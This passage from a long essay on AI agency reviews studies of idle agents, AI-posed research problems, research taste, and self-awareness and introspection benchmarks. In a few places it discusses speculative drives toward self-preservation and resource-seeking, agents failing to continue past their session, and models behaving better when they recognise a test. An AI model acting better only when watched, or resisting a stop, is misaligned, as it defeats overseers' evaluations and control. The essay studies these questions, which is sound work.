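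The comparison with evolution is also imperfect. Evolution never selected humans for stopping when told, but developers can include training tasks in which the right response is to stop, ask or report failure. Such training would aim for the behaviour GPT-5.5 showed when it ran out of budget. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that developers reward behaviour and can't directly choose the motive behind it, so a system may stop when told for reasons that later lead it to carry on. This is possible, but it makes their prediction harder to test on assigned work. If a general drive exists, it should be easier to see in a system that has no task.

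### What agents did with no task

Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, tried this in September 2025 with six models: OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and xAI's Grok 4. Each model had three runs of ten cycles, for 18 runs in all. In each cycle, the model could think, save and search notes, and message a human operator, and it ended the cycle by writing a private note to itself. The harness then immediately started the next cycle with the whole history in the model's input.

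Each agent's prompt included the line "You have no external task and can do what you want." The prompt also described the agent as designed for continuous exploration and required it to proactively choose what to explore. The agents therefore had a standing instruction to find something to do, even though they were assigned no task.

Szeider sorted the runs into three patterns. In seven of them, the agent set itself a project and worked on it in stages. In four, it ran experiments on itself. In the remaining seven, it developed philosophical ideas about its own nature.

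| Model | Projects | Experiments on itself | Philosophy about itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 7 | 4 | 7 |

One of the o3 runs shows how far a project could go. The agent began by reviewing what it already knew about how ants find food. Ants leave trails of chemicals called pheromones, and programmers have copied the method to search for good routes through a network. Simulated ants mark the routes that work well, and later ants tend to follow them. While considering how such programs fail, the agent proposed adding a "negative pheromone" to mark routes to avoid. Over the next few cycles, it wrote out the algorithm, analysed a simple case with two routes, and connected the idea to methods for keeping a learning system away from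 dangerous actions. It then wrote a program to test the idea.

The agent could not run code, so it worked through the program by hand, found four bugs and ended the run with a plan to fix them. Nobody had asked it to do any of this. Still, nobody has run the algorithm, so it may not work or reduce failures as the agent predicted.

Other agents studied themselves. One Gemini agent predicted that it would begin its next cycle with a message to the operator about predictability, but began by reading its notes. It recorded the failed prediction as an exciting discovery. Szeider thinks the most plausible explanation for such remarks is the agents' training on human writing, and doesn't take the remarks as signs of consciousness.

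Some models were strikingly consistent across runs, but the study had only three runs per model and used settings that allowed little randomness, so the similarity is less surprising than it looks. The operator may also have influenced the agents. For example, the operator told the Gemini agent that its purpose was unguided exploration. The Claude and Gemini agents, which mostly focused on themselves, sent between five and eight messages per run on average, while o3 sent fewer than one.

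In the 18 runs, no agent asked for more capabilities or tried to continue after its session ended. This is weak evidence against the idea that current models have general drives to gain resources or preserve themselves, because the agents could do little except write notes and messages. However, any of them could have asked the operator for a better tool.

Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) found much less activity in a later study, *Read and Ignore*. They gave ten models up to 50 turns in simulated public services, such as a hospital planning its ward staffing. The files contained real work, including overdue decisions and conflicting records. In 1,800 runs the prompt was open-ended, for example "Do what you want." The agents read the records in 96.9% of these runs, but produced a document or chose a task in only 18.7%. In 80.3% they wrote nothing and carried on until they ran out of turns or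 time, often rereading the same files. When the prompt asked for a summary, the agents produced something in 86.0% of runs.

The models did barely better when there was work to do than in an empty environment, where 16.0% of runs produced something. In about a third of the open-ended runs, the agent said it needed an instruction. The agents had no way to contact anyone, so some of these might have asked for work if they could. Producing a file was not necessarily an achievement. Apertus-8B, a small open model, produced something in 90% of its runs, but more than half of its runs produced only boilerplate.

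The later study used a different setup from Szeider's. Claude Sonnet 4 found something to do in all three of its runs in Szeider's experiment, but in only 32.2% of its runs in the later study. The prompt and harness may account for much of the difference, because Szeider told the agent to explore, restarted it automatically and gave it somebody to talk to. The two studies also counted different things. Szeider's table includes an agent that reflected on its own nature for ten cycles, which the later study might have counted as producing nothing.

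The idle agents are evidence against the view that training on assigned tasks reliably leaves models with a drive to find more work. They are weaker evidence about the strongest models of 2026, because most of the ten models were small or older. When Kozachek and Srivastava told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to look at the files and see what needed doing, it worked on one of the real problems in 87% of its runs, compared with 3.1% for the nine other models. It also wrote a file that contradicted the records in 35% of its runs. This result comes from one model with a standing instruction, but it suggests that newer models might be much less idle. A better test would repeat Szeider's design with newer models, over hundreds of cycles and with several wordings of the prompt.

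### What would make a goal its own

Even if an agent starts a project nobody requested, the goal may not be its own in any deeper sense. People use several tests for whether a goal is an agent's own, and these lead to different conclusions. Three useful cases for comparing them are a thermostat set to 20°C, a woman who takes up beekeeping after a neighbour gives her a hive, and the o3 agent with its negative pheromones.

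Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, argue that an agent's goals and actions must relate back to what it has experienced and learned as an individual. The thermostat doesn't meet this condition, because somebody else set its target temperature and nothing in its past affects that target. The beekeeper does, because she came to care about bees through what happened to her after her neighbour supplied the hive.

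The o3 agent is a mixed case. It arrived at negative pheromones by building on its notes from earlier cycles, so this goal has a history within the run. But all three o3 runs and all three GPT-5 runs produced projects, which suggests that the general tendency to build something came from training and not from anything in the run. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil exclude single-celled organisms for a similar reason, because how they react seems to depend on what kind of organism they are, not on what each has learned. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil concluded that the language models of 2024 were not yet agents, but thought that systems combining them with other components might become agents.

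**Endorsement.** This test asks whether a system would keep a goal after reflecting on it. We might hesitate to call smoking a person's own goal if she wishes she didn't want cigarettes. The thermostat can't reflect on its target temperature, but the beekeeper can ask herself whether her hobby is worth the stings. The o3 agent wrote approvingly of its design, but a model that has learned from human writing can easily produce approving sentences. The agent's approval would be more convincing if it dropped the project when given a good reason and kept it when given a bad one. Nobody tried this with o3, although a Claude Opus agent did change direction after the operator questioned one of its arguments.

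**Persistence.** The thermostat is persistent. If someone opens a window, it will keep turning the heating on until the room is back at 20°C. The beekeeper may lose interest by winter. Persistence therefore can't be enough to make a goal one's own, though a goal that vanishes at the first distraction hardly counts as a goal. The o3 agent kept to its project for most of the ten cycles, but the harness restarted it and returned its notes each time, and nobody offered it anything else to do. A harder test would be to interrupt the agent with another job and see whether it went back to its ant project.

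**A stake in the outcome.** The beekeeper loses something she cares about if her bees die, whereas the thermostat has nothing at stake if the room gets cold. The o3 agent is no worse off in any way the experiment could detect if the pheromone algorithm is useless. Jaeger would expect this of any algorithm, because algorithms don't have to maintain themselves as living things do. An agent rewarded for learning progress has a little more at stake, since failure changes its reward and its later behaviour, but its designers decided what counts as failure.

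The results also depend on where an observer sets a system's boundary. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) consider four common conditions of agency: having a boundary, being the source of one's actions, having a goal, and adapting behaviour to reach it. They argue that whether a system meets any of these depends on a prior choice by the observer. For example, a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20°C can be described as having 20°C as its goal, and one could claim that a rock has the goal of rolling downhill. Some further principle has to separate meaningful goals from these trivial ones.

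Abel and colleagues call the observer's choice arbitrary, which slightly overstates the point if the observer has a purpose. They mention one such purpose themselves when they follow Dennett in saying that we can treat something as having a goal when this helps us explain or predict it. We can predict a rock's path from the slope alone, but knowing that the o3 agent was trying to test an algorithm helps a great deal in predicting its ninth cycle. The language model alone has little persistence of its own, because the notes and the restarts come from outside it. If we include the harness, the whole system keeps a record of its project and returns to it, and a company would be leaving that whole system switched on overnight.

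## Posing new problems in research

The o3 agent that thought of marking bad routes with a "negative pheromone" had posed a research problem that nobody gave it. New questions are easy to produce, since a program could write "Does A affect B?" for every pair of nouns in a dictionary, but most of those would be worthless. A researcher needs questions that other people can learn from and that are worth the work of answering, and it may take years to find out which questions those are.

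### A definition of open-endedness

*Open-endedness* is the capacity to keep producing things that an observer finds both new and learnable. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024), a position paper from Google DeepMind, expresses this idea mathematically.

In their definition, a system produces a series of artifacts X₁, X₂, X₃ and so on, which could be game strategies, aircraft designs or scientific papers. An observer who has seen the series up to time t tries to predict the artifact that appears at a later time T. The *loss* ℓ(t, T) measures how wrong the prediction is, and E[ℓ(t, T)] is the average loss over anything random in the process. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions.

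*Novelty*: for every t and every T > t, there is some T′ > T for which

E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

Novelty means that if the observer stopped learning at some moment, every artifact after that would eventually be followed by one the observer found harder to predict.

*Learnability*: for every T, and all t and t′ with t < t′ < T,

E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

Learnability means that an observer predicts the same artifact better after seeing more of the series.

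Random noise, such as television static, lacks novelty. A viewer can learn that each dot is equally likely to be any shade, but tomorrow's static is no harder to predict than today's. If someone keeps switching the television to arbitrary new channels, the viewer may be surprised every time, but the series is not learnable because the old channels give no clue to the next one.

Whether a game-playing program is open-ended can depend on the observer. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, played moves that professionals rarely would. Players improved by studying these moves, yet the program kept finding strategies that beat even people who had studied its earlier ones. It was therefore open-ended to human experts, who found it both novel and learnable. An observer who already knew the perfect strategy would find nothing new in any version of the program, while an average player would eventually find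 its style too strange to learn from.

A growing science roughly meets the conditions that Hughes and colleagues set. They imagine a student reading another laboratory's papers. A student who knows only Newton's mechanics would find Maxwell's equations hard to predict, quantum mechanics harder, and modern particle physics harder still, yet each paper helps the student anticipate the next. Their learnability condition, taken literally, requires that extra reading never make predictions worse. This is too strict for any real science, since one mistaken paper can make the next one harder to predict. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest a weaker version, in which extra reading only has to be unlikely to make predictions worse.

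The definition has no separate term for whether an artifact is interesting. That judgement is implicit in the loss, because the observer decides which features are worth predicting. The student, for example, ignores a paper's font and pays attention to its method. Choe and Mann left open how to measure the quality of a posed problem, and this definition doesn't provide a measure either. A system could keep producing more intricate chess puzzles forever and count as open-ended for an observer who likes them.

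### Why superhuman intelligence might need it

Hughes and colleagues define artificial superhuman intelligence as the ability to perform a wide range of tasks better than any human can. They conclude that any such intelligence must be open-ended, because human societies gain knowledge and technology through open-ended invention.

They also argue that training on a fixed collection of text alone will not produce this ability. Once an observer has learned everything there is to learn about the collection, a model of it can no longer surprise them. The model may seem endlessly novel to a person, but only because nobody can remember that much. They doubt that anyone could efficiently gather the necessary data in advance, because a researcher has to adapt to what earlier experiments found, and people rarely record that process in full.

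The conclusion depends on what counts as a task. If running a research programme counts, a system that outdoes people at every task must be able to find new problems, almost by definition. But if the tasks are only problems that somebody has already stated, a system could solve all of them better than any person and still never find a new one. The argument about fixed data also applies less directly to an agent that runs experiments and reads the results. Hughes and colleagues allow for this, since they expect that a model could keep recombining ideas in its input if something outside it checked which combinations were valid.

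### A loop that makes its own problems

Some systems already invent problems for themselves, usually by repeating four steps:

1. Propose a new problem, often by changing an old one.
2. Discard problems that are too easy, too hard or uninteresting.
3. Attempt the rest.
4. Keep the successes, and use them as starting points for new problems.

POET, a system from 2019, generated new terrains for simulated agents to cross. It made small random changes to existing terrains, looked for challenging ones that separated good agents from bad, and trained an agent on each. It sometimes moved an agent to a different terrain. Some agents eventually crossed terrains that direct training could not teach them to cross, because they had learned something useful on other terrains. The small changes kept the series learnable, since each terrain resembled earlier ones.

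Later systems use a language model for some of the steps. In Voyager, which plays the building game *Minecraft*, a language model proposes the next task, and the system stores each skill it has verified in a library for later use. Language models can also help with the second step. Their training text includes a great deal about what people find interesting, so they can act as what Hughes and colleagues call a *proxy observer*, a stand-in inside the system for the people it is meant to serve. This addresses a weakness of learning progress as a reward, which measures whether a system is improving but not whether anyone cares about the improvement.

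Loops that generate new problems have so far run out of new things to do. AdA, a DeepMind agent, trained on a space of 25 billion possible tasks, but the novelty of its abilities levelled off after about a month. POET would stop producing anything new once its agents could cross every terrain its designers had made possible. Mathematics has no such limit, but Hughes and colleagues warn that a system exploring it might get lost in obscure theorems. In a space that large, success would depend mostly on how well the system filters out unimportant problems.

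### 665 problems in geometry

Chen and Jiang (2026), in *Can LLM generate interesting mathematical research problems?*, built the first half of such a loop for differential geometry, the study of curved spaces. One language model wrote a problem and explained why it was good, another criticised it, and the first revised it. They repeated this until the critic accepted the problem as unsolved, logically sound and difficult enough for senior mathematicians. The models were GPT-5 and GPT-5.3.

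Chen and Jiang told both models that a good problem should show deep insight, connect different fields and be simple to state, and gave the Riemann hypothesis, the Atiyah–Singer index theorem and the Poincaré conjecture as examples. They also chose 200 research directions, some quite narrow, such as building new minimal surfaces by gluing simpler ones together. They asked for five problems in each direction and ended up with 665, so presumably some attempts failed or overlapped.

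Chen and Jiang report that "many" of the problems were unknown to experts and had research value. They don't give a number, name the judges or describe how the judges decided, so the share of the 665 problems that proved valuable is unknown. The critic's approval adds little evidence, because the critic was a closely related model working from the same description.

One of the two problems they print shows why the checking matters. It concerns *exotic spheres*, high-dimensional shapes that can be stretched into an ordinary sphere, but not smoothly. In its final form, the problem is whether an exotic sphere can be the *soul* of a space without negative curvature (the kind a saddle has) and, if so, how few extra dimensions the space needs. The soul is a compact core from which the rest of the space extends, as an endless cylinder extends from a circle.

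That form of the problem has a short answer. In 1974, Detlef Gromoll and Wolfgang Meyer found an exotic sphere in seven dimensions that has no negative curvature. Extending this sphere along a straight line, as we would extend a circle to make a cylinder, gives a space with only one more dimension, and the sphere is its soul. The problem also includes a question about more twisted spaces, which this construction doesn't cover, but the two questions are worded as if they were equivalent. Neither the critic nor the human check caught this.

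Chen and Jiang call the problems "not so exciting" and note that the agent produced nothing like the Poincaré conjecture. People often learn what a good question is by failing to answer a bad one, but Chen and Jiang didn't have the agent attempt its own problems, so it couldn't discover that one of them was partly trivial and ask a better question.

### Ideas before and after anyone tries them

A proposal can look better than the research it leads to. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) recruited more than 100 researchers in language processing to write ideas and review them blind. The reviewers rated a language model's ideas as more novel than the human experts' ideas. In a follow-up, *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), the same three researchers had 43 experts each spend over 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned idea. When blind reviewers scored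 the finished work, scores for novelty, excitement and effectiveness fell significantly more for the model's ideas than for the human ideas, and the model's earlier lead disappeared.

The models in those studies are now old, so the size of the gap may have changed. But the studies show that a reader's first impression of an idea is a poor substitute for trying it. This is a weakness of any evaluation that judges only the proposal, including the one for the geometry problems.

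In *Priced Guidance*, Wen, Ma and Liang (2026) measure how much help a model needs to arrive at an idea that researchers later published, rather than asking anyone how good an idea looks. The method resembles the game Twenty Questions. The model writes a multiple-choice question about the hidden idea and assigns a probability to each answer. A second model, the guide, is given a summary of the paper and picks an answer. If the first model assigned that answer probability p, the answer counts as −log₂ p *bits* of help, which is almost zero when p is close to 1. For example, a model might assign probabilities of 0.45 to language processing, 0.25 to robotics and 0.30 to computer vision. If the guide picks computer vision, that counts as −log₂ 0.30, or about 1.74 bits.

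When the model settles on an idea, it writes a proposal, and a third model checks whether the proposal matches the paper in its main object and mechanism. If the whole exchange uses K bits, the same model without a guide would reach the paper's idea with probability at least 2^−K, because it could pick all the right answers by itself.

They ran five models on 87 popular deep-learning papers from May to September 2026, after removing papers that the models could recall from their titles. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 did best, with a median score of 69.9 bits (lower is better), which means at least a one in a billion trillion chance of reaching a particular idea without help. Combining three models lowered the median to 55.8 bits, making that minimum chance about 18,000 times as high.

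One of the practice papers describes SkillNet, a shared library of skills for AI agents. The first 11.9 bits of guidance placed the idea within research on the memory of language agents. By 48.2 bits, the model had proposed a common library in which another model checks the contributions. The proposal still lacked the paper's organising principle, a map of how skills relate to one another, and the model reached an acceptable version at 64.1 bits. Claude Opus 5 needed most of its guidance for keywords it had missed, and in about a fifth of those cases the guide had to confirm the keyword's first two letters. The models could often find the right area, but their first guesses tended to miss the key concept.

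The models may have good ideas despite these tiny probabilities, because a field contains a vast number of possible papers. A good researcher might also need many hints to arrive at a stranger's paper, but no people took the test, so we can't compare. The figures are also lower limits, and a better guide or better questions would raise them. Wen and colleagues point out that their test measures whether a model can produce an idea at least once in many attempts, not whether it knows which ideas work. The guide makes every choice between options, which it can do only because it has seen the paper. A model working alone would have to choose without knowing how any of them would turn out.

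### Who chose the question?

AI's strongest recent results in mathematics mostly involve solving problems rather than posing them. In February 2026, OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten problems of the First Proof challenge. Leading experts supplied the problems, according to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026). The experts had already solved them before the model tried.

Open problems are a harder test. Many of those that AI systems have tried come from Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who posed many hundreds before his death in 1996. The mathematician Thomas Bloom's website lists 1,217 of them, of which 652 were unsolved when the research organisation Epoch AI asked him to choose his favourites. He picked 68 that he considered both significant and difficult. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that five models then got one attempt at each problem,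 with a budget of $300 and 72 hours to work. The proof had to be in a form that a computer could check.

GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and the four other models solved none. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved five, at a total cost of more than $220,000. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the problems had solutions by 29 October, many of them from the more than 700 proofs OpenAI released that month.

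Bloom chose only problems whose solution would be worth a paper in a high-level journal if a person had found it. By that standard, these are important results. But a model that solves an Erdős problem doesn't have to judge whether the problem matters, because mathematicians had already established its importance. Erdős posed it, others worked on it for decades, and Bloom ranked it above hundreds of other problems.

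Choosing a research question can mean posing a new one or picking one from a list, and these are different skills. A model could choose a problem from Bloom's website, which would take some judgement, though Erdős had already posed it. We can't tell from the 700 proofs in OpenAI's release whether staff supplied every question, a program worked through a catalogue, or the model picked some of the questions itself.

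Problems can also be selected after the work is done. In August, OpenAI presented ten results on long-standing problems, which an internal version of Astra had found for less than $2,000 each. Willison (2026), a software developer, noted that the company did not disclose how many other problems it had spent the same amount on and failed to solve. If it tried a thousand problems and published the ten it solved, the selection would reflect which problems the model could solve, but a reader could easily mistake it for good judgment in choosing problems.

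OpenAI's best-known result of this kind is a disproof of Erdős's conjecture about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. According to OpenAI's statement on the website Human Progress, the result came up while the company was evaluating an unreleased model. The company says it regularly evaluates its models on open research problems, which suggests that people supplied the problem, even if the solution surprised them.

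A case from cryptography comes closer to problem finding. Willison reports that Anthropic spent $100,000 using Claude to find weaknesses in cryptographic methods. The prompts gave it a standing instruction to skip the easy finds and do proper research into hard ones. People chose the field and set the standard, but they did not assign specific weaknesses, so the model had to find them itself.

### Automated research with human priorities

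AI research itself has the same division of labour. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that the company defines this as a system that completes well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

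Agents already seem to be changing how OpenAI's staff work. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in mid-August, as Fortune (2026) reports, and several teams stopped holding office hours for technical problems because agents now handle much of that work. But OpenAI writes in *Research acceleration* (2026) that people still decide what the company researches, which findings it follows up, and when to scale up, pause or release a system.

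These are the company's own measurements, and more experiments don't necessarily mean more discoveries. If agents make experiments easy to run, a poor choice of question matters less because a team can try ten ideas and drop nine, although somebody then has to judge ten sets of results. Easier experiments can therefore make up for poor choices of question in fields where experiments are fast, but they help much less where a single trial takes a year.

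We also can't tell from this arrangement what the systems can do. A company might keep people in charge of priorities because its models choose badly, or because it wants to control what they work on however well they choose. To tell these reasons apart, it would have to let a model set the priorities for some projects and compare the results with those of similar projects where people set them.

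### Can a model learn taste?

Training a model to solve problems is comparatively simple when a computer can check the answer within minutes. The value of a good research question may not be clear for years, and until then most of the training methods that work for proofs and code would have nothing to reward.

AI can learn even when feedback comes long after a decision. A Go program is rewarded only at the end of a game, long after the move that decided it, but it can learn by playing millions of games. Science is too slow for that, but it has a long record of past research whose outcomes are already known. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) used this record in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*. They used 2.1 million papers published up to 2024 to form about 720,000 pairs from the same field and period, in which one paper had far more citations than the other. They then trained language models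 to predict from the titles and abstracts which paper in a pair had more citations.

The table gives the percentage of pairs that the models judged correctly with the papers in both orders. The researchers tested the models on papers from the training period and on papers from 2025, after that period had ended.

| Model | Up to 2024: before training | Up to 2024: after training | 2025: before training | 2025: after training |
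|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 58.1 | 77.3 | 64.7 | 80.9 |
| Qwen3-30B | 69.7 | 82.7 | 71.7 | 83.1 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 46.3 | 57.9 | 45.5 | 58.7 |

The improvement carried over to the newer papers, so the models had learned more than a list of famous titles. In one example, the model correctly picked a paper on a training algorithm over one on producing synthetic data, on the grounds that algorithms stay useful while methods for making data change quickly. An experienced researcher might sensibly give the same reason. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, without this special training, scored 81.6% on the older papers, almost as high as the best trained model. It may have learned similar judgement from general training, but it may also have remembered which papers became well known.

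Tong and colleagues then used the trained judge to teach another model to propose ideas. Given a paper, the model writes a group of G follow-up ideas, and the judge compares every pair of them. The reward for an idea is the share of its comparisons that it wins:

rᵢ = (number of other ideas that idea i beats) / (G − 1)

This replaces a reward that would take years to obtain with one that takes seconds. After training, the model reportedly proposes ideas with higher potential impact than it did before. But AI judges made that comparison too, and nobody has carried out the ideas and measured how often the resulting papers are cited.

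The substitute reward differs from real scientific value in ways that probably matter. The judge learned from abstracts of finished papers, which usually include findings, but it has to rate ideas that have no findings yet. Its training would not reflect the gap that Si, Hashimoto and Yang found between proposals and finished work. The published record also contains only questions that somebody pursued, so a model can't learn from it about the good questions that everyone overlooked. The papers from 2025 had been out for little more than a year at most, long enough to become popular but not to start a new field.

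Citations also measure what a research community already values. Csikszentmihalyi concluded from the careers of his art students that teachers, critics and curators help decide which new work survives, so a model could reasonably start by learning such experts' judgments. But a model that learned them perfectly might propose questions like those cited now and avoid ones that would change what people cite.

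Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, think this limit goes deeper than the choice of reward. They use the philosopher Margaret Boden's distinction between combining familiar ideas, exploring a way of thinking, and transforming it so that previously inconceivable thoughts become possible. They argue that current agents can combine and explore but not transform, because an agent chooses its actions by predicting likely text. Even a new tool that it invents comes from a model of what people have already written. They say that GPT-5.2 extended known examples rather than going beyond them when it found a new formula in theoretical physics by spotting a pattern in simpler cases.

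The geometry agent did not produce another Poincaré conjecture, which fits their view, although almost all mathematicians fail that test too. The argument from prediction is weaker. A long chain of steps, each of them likely, can lead to an idea nobody has had, just as ordinary inferences can prove a surprising theorem. An agent that runs experiments also gets results that nobody has written down. Franceschelli and Musolesi accept that further training could push a model away from human patterns, and that it may be impossible to test systematically for transformational creativity. They suggest watching for results like a new programming paradigm or an unprecedented artistic style.

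Researchers could also gather less dramatic evidence by asking a model to choose questions, mixing them with questions that experts chose, and paying people or agents to work on all of them without revealing where each came from. Reviewers could compare the first results within months, which would show whether the model's ideas still lose more of their appeal than human ones when somebody tries them. It would take much longer to learn whether any of the questions had opened up a new line of research.

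## Knowing its own abilities and circumstances

A system that chooses its own research questions has to judge which ones it can answer. Similarly, when the office assistant notices the missing approval, it has to work out how sure it is, what it is allowed to do, whom to tell and how much time is left. This is functional awareness, which doesn't require the assistant to feel anything.

### Four kinds of awareness

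*AI Awareness* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a review that draws on psychology and AI, divides functional awareness into four kinds according to what the system is aware of. *Metacognition* covers the system's own thinking, *self-awareness* covers its identity, knowledge and limits, *social awareness* covers people and their norms, and *situational awareness* covers the rest of its circumstances.

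For metacognition, the assistant needs information about how it reached a conclusion and how far to trust it. A colleague's message and an entry in the purchasing system led it to infer that the approval is missing, but it hasn't opened the attachments, which may include a signed form. If it notices this gap, it can check the attachments before it alarms anyone. Without metacognition, it may report a guess as a fact or keep rereading messages that have already settled the matter.

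Self-awareness requires the assistant to know its own tools and permissions. If it can send messages but not make phone calls, it should ask the finance director to confirm the approval in writing. An assistant that is wrong about its abilities might promise to phone the director. The manager would then think somebody was dealing with the problem and do nothing until the price had expired.

The approval is missing because the colleague thinks the director's word was enough, while the purchasing department is waiting for a record and the manager doesn't know there is a problem. An assistant that keeps track of who knows what, and who has the authority to act, will write to the director. One that doesn't might remind the colleague, who considers the matter closed, or ask the supplier for more time and reveal that the order is in doubt.

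Situational awareness requires knowing the date and the state of the company's systems, and having some idea of what will happen next. A message to the director that would be useful on Thursday may no longer help by Monday. If the director is on a plane until Friday night, the assistant has to find someone else who can confirm the approval. Researchers also use the term for a model's knowledge of whether it is in training, in a test or in ordinary use. A model that recognises a test might behave better there than in a real office.

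### AwarenessBench

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AwarenessBench*, turned the four kinds into a test of 15 abilities with 14,381 items.

| Kind | Abilities tested | Example of a task |
|---|---|---|
| Metacognition | Tracking its own reasoning, judging its confidence, rating its own thinking | Solve a problem that contains irrelevant facts, then list the facts it used |
| Self-awareness | Knowing what it knows, knowing what it is, recognising its own writing, giving stable answers about itself | Answer whether it needs three meals a day to live |
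| Social awareness | Following other people's beliefs, implied meanings, cultural norms and social cues | Work out where one character thinks another character thinks a turnip is |
| Situational awareness | Understanding causes, recognising misuse, planning, identifying its stage of development | Judge whether a text comes from training, a test or ordinary use |

The overall score, out of 100, gives each of the four kinds equal weight. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest of the 18 models with 66.1, followed by DeepSeek-R1 with 64.2 and GPT-5 in its reasoning mode with 63.6. The lowest score was 45.8. None of the models is newer than August 2025, so the results are for an earlier generation than the one that succeeded at ARC-AGI-3.

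Li and colleagues also gave a 153-question version to 36 people. Engineers averaged 66.7, doctoral students 65.8 and high-school students 62.7. The best model scored 66.8 on this version and the median model 57.9. Compared with people, models were weakest in metacognition and self-awareness. Even the lowest-scoring human group beat the median model by 18.1% in metacognition and by 50.6% in self-awareness.

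The large gap in self-awareness rests on very little human data. Two of the four abilities it covers didn't suit people, so the researchers left them out of the comparison. For recognising one's own writing, they assigned every human group 100% because three people in a pilot had made no mistakes. Knowing what one knows is therefore the only ability with a measured human result. The metacognition score could reward a model for overrating itself, because one of its three parts is a questionnaire on which the model rates its own thinking, and the researchers treat high ratings as evidence of ability.

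Other choices worked against the models. For five of the social and situational abilities, the researchers removed questions that three older models had all answered correctly. They still report that the median model beat the best human group by 26.9% in social awareness. This is hard to reconcile with their statement that it beat people on only one individual ability, identifying its stage of development. The test supports the general conclusion that models' awareness is uneven, but it can't be used to compare them precisely with people.

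### Forecasting its own failures

A system that chooses its own work especially needs to know when it is likely to fail, because nobody else has checked that it can do the work. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, tested this with ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, an OpenAI model. They asked it for 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, which uses differential equations to study curved shapes. It had to choose ones it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling in one or two sessions, and to give a probability of success for each.

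Copies of the model then worked on the list for almost three weeks, using web search and software, while other copies reviewed their work. A computer checked the proofs, although a few assume geometric facts that the checker's library lacks. The researchers excluded 13 conjectures that were already settled or badly stated. For the other 87, the model had forecast an average 61.7% chance of success, which implies about 54 successes, but it settled nine (10.3%).

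To measure the error, they used the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between a forecast pᵢ and the outcome yᵢ, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure:

B = [(p₁ − y₁)² + (p₂ − y₂)² + … + (p_N − y_N)²] / N

On a scale where zero is perfect, the model scored 0.351. It would have done better by forecasting 50% every time, which would have scored 0.25, or 10.3% for every conjecture, which would have scored about 0.09.

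Yet the forecasts tended to be higher for the conjectures that the model settled. If we pick one conjecture that it settled and one that it didn't, the settled one had the higher forecast about 71% of the time. The model settled four of the 17 conjectures with forecasts of at least 75% (24%), compared with five of the other 70 (7%). There were only nine successes, and the same argument sometimes settled several linked conjectures, so it is uncertain exactly how well the forecasts rank conjectures. Still, a mathematician could reasonably use such forecasts to decide what to try first, though not to predict how many attempts will succeed.

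Some of the overconfidence may come from letting the model choose its own problems. A model that keeps only the problems that look promising will keep many whose difficulty it has underestimated, even if its forecasts across all problems are right on average. An assistant that looks for its own work would select problems in the same way.

Selection can't be the whole explanation, though, because models also overestimate themselves on tasks that people choose for them. *Blind Spots* (2026) compares models' forecasts with their results on tasks that require typing commands into a computer. Every model was overconfident. The gap ranged from 13 percentage points for GLM-5.2 on one set of tasks to 41 for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B on a harder set.

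### Three ways to be right about oneself

Suppose the manager asks the assistant whether it could be wrong about the approval, and it correctly answers that it could. It may have learned from *training text* that a careful assistant gives this answer, in which case it would answer the same way however good its evidence was. It may have *observed its own output*, for example by rereading a note in which it had recorded that it did not open the attachments. Or it may have *access to an internal state*, something inside the network that varies with the strength of the evidence and affects the answer.

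The second route is useful in an office, but the manager could read the same note. Only the third gives the assistant information about itself that an outsider lacks.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) proposes four conditions for the third route. The model's report of its state must be accurate, it must depend causally on that state, and the state's influence must not pass through the model's own output. The model must also represent the state as its own before reporting it. For example, if researchers stimulate a model until it completes "I am thinking about" with "love", it may have produced the word without first representing the thought as its own.

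Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, tested Claude models by *concept injection*. He recorded the numbers inside a model, called *activations*, as it processed a request to talk about a particular word. He subtracted the average activations for other words and added the difference to the model's activations while asking whether it noticed an injected thought. The text contained no clue to the concept, so the model could not identify it by recalling a memorised answer or reading carefully. The model also had to report the injection before it mentioned the word. Claude Opus 4.1 did so correctly in about 20% of trials with the best settings, and gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection.

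Lindsey also injected concepts while asking unrelated questions whose answer was no, to test whether injection just made the model more likely to say yes. The model did not say yes more often. He did not directly show that the model represented the state as its own, and he notes that the vivid details in its reports may be invented.

Zou, Sun and colleagues (*A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, 2026) designed a version of the task that a model was less likely to pass by accident. They gave three small models a prompt with ten labelled words and either injected a concept at one of the words or changed nothing, so the text was identical in both cases. The model had to give the label of the word where the concept was injected, or answer "none". The researchers read its choice from the first token of the answer, before it had written anything it could use as a clue.

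| Model | Identified the altered word | Answered "none" when nothing had changed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% |
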